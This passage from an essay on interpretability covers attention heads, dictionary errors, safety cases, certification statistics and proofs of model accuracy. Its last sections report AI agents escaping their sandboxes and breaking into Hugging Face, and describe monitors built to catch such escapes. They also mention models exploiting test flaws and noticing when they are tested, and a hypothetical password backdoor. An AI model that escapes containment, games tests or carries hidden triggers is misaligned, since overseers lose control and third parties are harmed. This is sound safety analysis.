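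Two other heads were puzzling for the opposite reason. They attended to the names as the name movers did, but lowered the probability of whichever name they attended to, which on this task was mostly the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that these negative heads help by making the model's predictions less confident, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) explained one of the two heads by studying it on the kind of text the model was trained on, beyond this one task. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, the head lowers that word's probability. This stops the model from copying too readily and makes its probabilities more accurate overall. The mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. The behavior that had seemed odd in sentences about Mary and John was part of a routine function that one narrow task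 could not reveal. The guess about hedging was roughly right.

The same mechanism explains some of the compensation when researchers remove a head. Suppose one head adds 3 to the score for "Mary", other heads add 2, and the suppressing head subtracts 1 because the first head already raises that score so much. The total is 4. If we remove the first head, we might expect the score to fall by 3, to 1. But there is now less to suppress, so in this example the suppressing head subtracts nothing and the score is 2. The network has made up part of the loss even though no backup head has become active.

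Mill's rule fails here because the effects of the two heads don't simply add. According to *Copy Suppression*, this process explains 39% of the compensation in one narrow task, and several other mechanisms also contribute. Anyone who inferred a dedicated backup from every failed removal would therefore count too many backups.

### What feature dictionaries leave out

Researchers often want a general inventory of what a network represents, with no particular algorithm in mind. For this they use sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. When researchers describe a circuit in terms of these features, they can include the difference between the approximation and the real activity as an error node, which restores the missing activity so that the network runs as before. Some of the network's computation may pass through these nodes,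 though nobody has interpreted their contents.

Engels and colleagues found that linear formulas based on the layer's original activity could predict 15% to 72% of the variance in this error, depending on the autoencoder, and 70% to 95% of the variance in its size. Larger dictionaries also tended to have large errors on the same words as smaller ones, so the errors are far from random.

They think the linearly predictable part of the error includes features that a larger dictionary could learn, and this part did shrink as dictionaries grew. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers when they fixed the number of active features. They then trained new autoencoders on each part of the error from one dictionary. These left 59% of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear part and 54% for the linear part, and the features learned from the nonlinear part were slightly harder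 to interpret. Both differences are small, but they are consistent with the nonlinear part containing fewer features that a dictionary could learn.

Part of the error could also come from choosing the wrong features to activate from an otherwise good dictionary, which would be similar to choosing a poor alignment. A better search for the active features reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Restoring each part of the error in turn improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear part isn't just harmless noise. It could still be many unrelated contributions rather than one mechanism, or it could come partly from the autoencoder itself.

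The residual depends on the tool, including the data used to train it. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained autoencoders solely on medical text, using about 195,000 questions and answers. These explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance than general-purpose autoencoders for the same models, and the remaining error was smaller and less linearly predictable. The general-purpose autoencoders had probably used most of their capacity on common patterns, leaving little for medical ones.

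The results of O'Neill and colleagues support the claim that much of the usual error in this domain consists of features a specialized dictionary can learn. They don't support the authors' stronger conclusion that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features the domain requires, because a nonlinear remainder persists and the authors don't show that the network can work without it.

Researchers call all of this unexplained material "dark matter", but they measure it in different ways. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that the published figures are not comparable because they have different denominators.

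| What the figure is a share of | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Variance in a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet | At most 35% unexplained |
| Variance in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, for ever larger dictionaries | A fitted minimum of 18.6% unexplained |
| Paths from input to output in an 18-layer model, weighted by strength | 39% pass through error nodes |
| Prompts that researchers tried to explain in Claude 3.5 Haiku | About three quarters without a satisfying explanation |

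The second of these figures is an extrapolation. The fitted formula gives the unexplained share as 0.186 + 2.708 × (dictionary size)^−0.317, which is about 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million. The share approaches 18.6% only for dictionaries far larger than any that researchers tested. Shi and colleagues add that such a limit describes one family of methods and hasn't been proved to hold for others. They also caution against saying that "about half" of the error is linearly predictable, as Engels and colleagues do in their summary. The statistic behind that claim averages over a layer's coordinates without giving more weight to those that vary more, so it doesn't necessarily equal a share of the total error.

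An explanation could capture over 90% of the variance in a model's representation of a concept and still miss the part that most affects the model's answer. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 report by Gurnee and others that split such a representation into two components. The smaller one typically held only 6% to 7% of the variance. When the researchers replaced it with the same component of a different concept, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials. Replacing the larger component had this effect in only 5%. The result comes from one task on models outsiders can't examine, and nobody seems to have replicated it.

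### What a second mechanism does to the first account

The size of a residual is therefore weak evidence for a hidden mechanism. A residual is better evidence when a proposed mechanism makes a risky prediction about the unexplained cases. The lexical account predicted "ale" where the positional account predicted "jam", and the reflexive account predicted that "cod" would not appear at a particular layer. Nobody has a comparable prediction for the nonlinear part of autoencoder error, so for now that error is better evidence that the dictionaries are incomplete than that the network contains something coherent they do not capture.

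How a second mechanism affects the autonomy of the first account depends on how much each contributes to the output. Suppose a model correctly answers "tea" to a question about the tenth of twenty groups, and we explain this by saying that it looked up the tenth position. If we change only the position, to the fourth group, the lexical and reflexive mechanisms still point to the tenth, and the answer may well remain "tea". The explanation then predicts the original answer correctly but not the answer after the change. By Woodward's standard of conditional irrelevance, it leaves out too much, because the other two variables still make a difference once we fix the position. For the first and last groups, where position dominates, the same explanation is much closer to complete.

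Some of what the positional account lacks is also high-level. "The entity in the question" and "a pointer to the answer" are as high-level as "the position of the group", and we can use them without mentioning units or weights. Adding them weakens the claim that the positional account can stand alone, but it strengthens the case for explaining the network at that level. The 44 fitted numbers support that case less strongly. We know how far the positional signal spreads at each point in the list only because researchers measured it in this network, and anyone who wants the exact probabilities needs those measurements.

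Backup heads are less of a threat, because they matter for some questions and not others. To explain why GPT-2 small output "Mary" and not "John", it is enough to say that John occurred twice. Swapping the names changes the output, whichever heads do the copying. But if we ask whether the model would still output "Mary" without its name movers, the explanation must include the backup heads.

If a circuit reproduces the network's output only when it includes error nodes, it depends on lower-level activity that its named features don't capture. Shi and colleagues report that the circuits built by Samuel Marks and colleagues performed much worse without the error nodes for the main channel between layers. Removing the error nodes for attention heads and other individual components did less harm. In another method, error nodes make the simplified network match the original exactly on a given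 prompt, so the match is not evidence that the named features are sufficient.

Removing the error nodes could itself damage the network, however, so a poor result doesn't prove that their specific values matter. A fairer test would take pairs of inputs on which all the named features have nearly the same values and swap only the error nodes' values. If the output hardly ever changed, those values would be irrelevant given the features, and the explanation could omit them even if the unexplained activity was large. If the output often changed, the explanation would need some of the information in the error nodes, even if the unexplained activity was small.

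## What partly faithful explanations can support in safety assurance

The value of an imperfect explanation matters in practice when a developer must decide whether to release a model. Companies in industries such as aviation and nuclear power justify similar decisions with a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risk. A safety case covers one system in one setting, so a case for a chatbot would not cover the same model running commands on a company's servers.

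### Four claims about one mechanism

Suppose a developer wants to show that a language model will not help anyone make poison. Researchers propose a high-level model H with one variable, R, which is 1 when a request is dangerous. In H, the model refuses when R is 1 and helps when R is 0. They carry out 1,000 interchange interventions, half of which should change the response, and the network does what H predicts in 900 of them. The developer might use this result to support any of four claims:

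1. The network contains this mechanism.
2. The mechanism controls refusals on the inputs tested.
3. It will also control them on new inputs.
4. No other mechanism makes the model help with poison.

The 100 failures only slightly weaken claim 1. If rival algorithms and untrained networks succeed only about 50% of the time in the same test, the 900 successes are hard to explain unless something in the network does roughly the job of R. Claim 2 holds for most of the tests. Copying R from a dangerous request into a harmless one usually made the model refuse, so in those tests R was controlling refusals and not merely recording them.

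To support claim 3, we need a reason to expect new requests to resemble the tested ones. A random sample of real requests gives us one, as long as people keep making the same kinds of request. Knowing why H fails can also help. If all 100 failures involved requests written as poems, we could expect H to fail more often on new poems than on other requests. But people who want poison will look for inputs on which the mechanism fails, so the failure rate on ordinary requests is a poor guide to the failure rate on their requests.

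Even a perfect match score can't establish claim 4. Suppose the model also helps anyone who types a certain password, whatever the value of R. If none of the 1,000 tests contains the password, H could pass all of them. Claims 1 and 2 would then be true of a dangerous model. To support claim 4, the developer has to show something about the parts of the network that H leaves out, for example that they can't turn a refusal into help. The developer could instead build a safety case that doesn't need claim 4, perhaps by putting a separate filter between the model and its users.

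Partial explanations are therefore better evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If researchers found the password mechanism, a few successful tests would be enough to stop the release, even if their account of it mispredicted one swap in five. A search that found no such mechanism would be much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

### What 2,000 tests without a failure show

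The developer could also test claim 3 directly, by running the model on 2,000 randomly chosen requests and checking that it responds safely, as H predicts. Suppose it does so every time. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure is

(1 − p)^2000.

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.15%, which is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model used 10 million times a day would fail 15,000 times a day.

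| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The bound also applies only to requests like those in the sample. If 2% of real requests come from people trying to get around refusals and the sample contains no such requests, the tests provide no evidence about 200,000 requests a day.

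The same arithmetic, applied to 2,000 interchange interventions, bounds how often H mispredicts the result of a swap, but swaps don't happen in normal use of the model. A network can fail many swaps and still refuse every dangerous request. The tiny AND network, for example, failed six swaps but answered all its inputs correctly.

An explanation adds nothing to the calculation, because someone who didn't know about R could run the same 2,000 requests and obtain the same bound. An explanation is only worth including in a safety case if it supports conclusions about inputs nobody has tested.

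### Certifying a match score

Researchers often watch their scores as the tests run, and stop or change what they test when they see something interesting. This makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable, because someone who checks often enough will eventually see a good score by luck. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this with confidence sequences. The researcher calculates a new range for the true score after every test, and there is at least a 95% chance that all the ranges contain it, so the researcher can safely stop at any point.

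One version uses only the number of tests and the fact that each score lies between 0 and 1. After 2,000 tests, its range extends 7 percentage points on either side of the average. A second version is based on an imaginary gambler who bets against every possible failure rate. If a given rate were the true one, the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20 by betting against it, so we can reject any rate against which the gambler does so. With Asiaee's limit on the size of the bets, 2,000 tests without a failure would rule out rates above about 0.3%. This bound is twice the one from the simple calculation because it allows us to look at the results early.

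The guarantee holds only if researchers specify in advance which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and draw the base inputs independently at random from that population. They may concentrate on swaps they expect to fail, provided they choose each one before seeing its result and correct for the uneven sampling. They must also account for every explanation they tried. Asiaee's simplest correction divides the permitted chance that the bound is wrong by the number of candidates. If H was the best of 100 candidates, 2,000 tests without a failure would give a bound of 0.38%, compared with 0.15% without the correction.

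In the first experiment, Asiaee trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, then made smaller versions by reducing one layer from 512 units. These smaller networks serve as the high-level model. In each test, every remaining unit had a fixed chance of receiving its value from another image. The table covers three versions with 256 units, and its last column shows how many tests the simpler method and the betting method each needed.

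| How the layer was reduced | Agreement when half the units are swapped | Agreement when a tenth are swapped | Tests needed to certify 90% at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the units that vary most | 68.9% | 99.0% | 1,141 or 64 |
| Merging units with fitted formulas | 55.9% | 98.4% | 1,219 or 93 |
| Keeping random units | 52.1% | 95.4% | 3,549 or 249 |

Betting makes certification much more efficient, but the first two columns matter more for safety. The same small network agrees with the original 99% or 69% of the time, depending on how much each swap changes. A certificate for the milder swaps is valid, but it would be misleading in a safety case that depended on the larger ones. The developer still has to justify the choice of swaps on grounds other than statistics.

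Asiaee's second experiment again used GPT-2 small and the sentences about Mary and John. It replaced the activity of selected attention heads in a disrupted run with their activity from a normal run, then measured how much of the model's preference for the right name this restored. Three heads restored 96.4% of the preference on average, and thirteen restored 97.2%. The betting method certified in 110 tests that the three heads restored at least 90%.

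This strongly supports claim 2 but has no bearing on claim 4. Three heads can restore nearly everything even when other heads do the same job, and the backup heads in this model show that such duplication occurs. Asiaee likewise distinguishes estimating a score reliably from showing that an explanation captures the right causal structure, and claims only to do the first.

A sampler that directed tests towards likely failures, learning from earlier ones, needed more tests than purely random sampling. In one task, the learning sampler took a median of 118 tests to show that a poor abstraction agreed with its network less than 70% of the time, while random sampling took 88. To certify a good abstraction, the learning sampler took 3,800 tests and random sampling took 1,217. But the poor abstraction failed nearly half its swaps, so random tests found failures quickly. The experiment doesn't show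 how the learning sampler would do against a failure that occurs once in a million swaps.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Testing checks inputs one at a time, but an explanation can show that many inputs must have the same outcome. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations this way to prove minimum levels of accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all, and the models' average accuracy on them was 99.92%.

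The transformers learned a simple method. They pay about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the number that is smaller by one, and they copy whatever they attend to. The order of the numbers hardly matters, except that the transformers produce their answer at the last position.

This understanding shortens the proof because a few checks can cover many inputs. For the input 12, 50, 31, 40, it is enough to check inputs that keep 50 as the largest number and 40 in last place, and fill the other places with numbers from the original list, but never with 12 and 31 together. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 12 and 31 can't cause a larger error than the worse of the two would alone. If the model is right on all these simpler inputs, it must be right on the original too.

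| Method of proof | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to group inputs further | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but with cruder estimates of the worst case | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The shorter proofs guarantee less because they have to assume that each part the explanation leaves out takes its most harmful value. The cruder estimates in the last row take the worst case of two quantities separately, even when both can't happen at once. The better estimates first separate a quantity's average from its small variations, and so assume fewer impossible combinations.

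A more faithful explanation should leave less room for bad assumptions. Gross and colleagues found some evidence of this when they compared models using proofs of the same length. They could prove higher accuracy for models whose attention was closer to the simple pattern. But even where this trend was clearest, it explained only about 41% of the variation between models.

Unlike a match score, a proof of this kind bears on claim 4, because it has to cover everything in the network, including mechanisms nobody has found. But it bounds average accuracy, so it doesn't rule out a rare mechanism. A guarantee of 95.3% leaves almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs unaccounted for, and a password that works on a single input could be among them.

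### Why small errors add up

Unexplained activity can make a proof fail even when it does no harm in practice. Suppose a model's answer depends on the sum of 100 small errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01, and the answer is wrong if the sum reaches 0.5. If the signs are random and independent, this happens in fewer than one in three million cases. But a proof that uses only the size of each error has to allow for all of them being positive, which gives a sum of 1, so it can't rule out failure on any input.

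The transformers had this problem. Their main pattern of attention was about 620 times as strong as the next one, so a description containing only the main pattern was very accurate. Each model computes that pattern by multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so they could prove almost nothing.

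Avoiding this requires knowing why the errors don't reinforce each other. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for this, and they suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about typical cases. This would help with noise, but a safety case is often about atypical inputs. Someone searching for a harmful input is trying to find one on which the errors do reinforce each other.

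Later work has applied the approach to other small networks. Researchers had proposed two rival algorithms to explain how networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group work. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) offers a new interpretation that yields shorter proofs and tighter bounds than the earlier two. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof about a part of an arithmetic network that earlier work had not explained. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs as a way to assess any causal explanation of a network, since accurate and simple explanations score better.

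These tasks all have an exact definition of a right answer, but "does not help anyone make poison" has none, and a proof can only establish what someone has stated formally. A language model also has far too many possible inputs for researchers to run them all and check a proof against the results.

### How much to rely on internal evidence

Researchers disagree about how faithful an explanation has to be before anyone should rely on it. Geiger and colleagues allowed that safety might require perfect faithfulness on some kinds of input. They think full access to a network lets researchers hold claims about it to the strictest experimental standard. With that access, each test is decisive for the case it covers, but there are still too many cases to test them all.

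*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* takes the view that any rigorous knowledge of how a model works should yield a guarantee. In its sketches of possible safety cases, Anthropic considers a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible. It hopes instead for an argument that others can check, ideally one that bounds the probability of catastrophe.

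Joshi and colleagues also describe pragmatic interpretability, the position that we should judge methods by measurable results and not by whether they explain the model. They reply that we need causal reasoning to tell when success on such a measure will carry over to new conditions. Each side seems right about a different use. If a method only has to flag suspicious behavior for further checks, its record of catching such behavior matters more than its faithfulness. But a good record on known cases is not enough when a developer cites the method as proof that nothing harmful remains.

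OpenAI's recent practice is closer to the first use. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

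The proposals mostly concern how developers train, contain and monitor a model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, they include cleaning the training data, penalizing models that exploit flaws in their tests, strengthening the isolated environments where models run, and keeping records that agents can't alter. They also call for developers to track whether models recognize when they are being tested. None of these measures requires a faithful account of the model's internal algorithm.

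By November, OpenAI's new processes included safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment (a model acting as its developers intend) to prevent harm during research. OpenAI therefore depends heavily on isolation and monitoring at that stage, and uses several layers of protection so that no single one has to be reliable.

Internal evidence has a modest place in those layers. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a monitoring system that begins with activation probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and human responders investigate serious alerts. A probe provides only what Joshi and colleagues call associational evidence, which can show that some activity predicts bad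 behavior but not that it causes it. This is much weaker evidence than a high-level model with a tested alignment would provide, but it may be enough for an early warning.

When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. This is like evidence for claim 2, because the company already knew about the incident when it built the safeguards. OpenAI's monitoring also flagged a separate escape in September within 15 minutes, which is better evidence that monitoring works on new cases, but it is only one case. Both results are for the monitoring as a whole, so they don't show how much the probes contributed.

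The value of an imperfect probe depends on how a developer combines it with other checks. Suppose a probe and a reviewer each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If both examine every action and their misses are unrelated, both miss 1% of the dangerous ones, but if they miss the same actions, that rises to 10%. If the reviewer examines only what the probe flags, the combination misses 19% when the misses are unrelated, and the reviewer mainly removes false alarms. To justify claiming 1%, a developer needs evidence that the two checks fail for different reasons. A partial explanation could help by showing where both might fail. If researchers found that both checks respond to an explicit plan to cheat, they would know to test them together on dangerous actions that involve no such plan.
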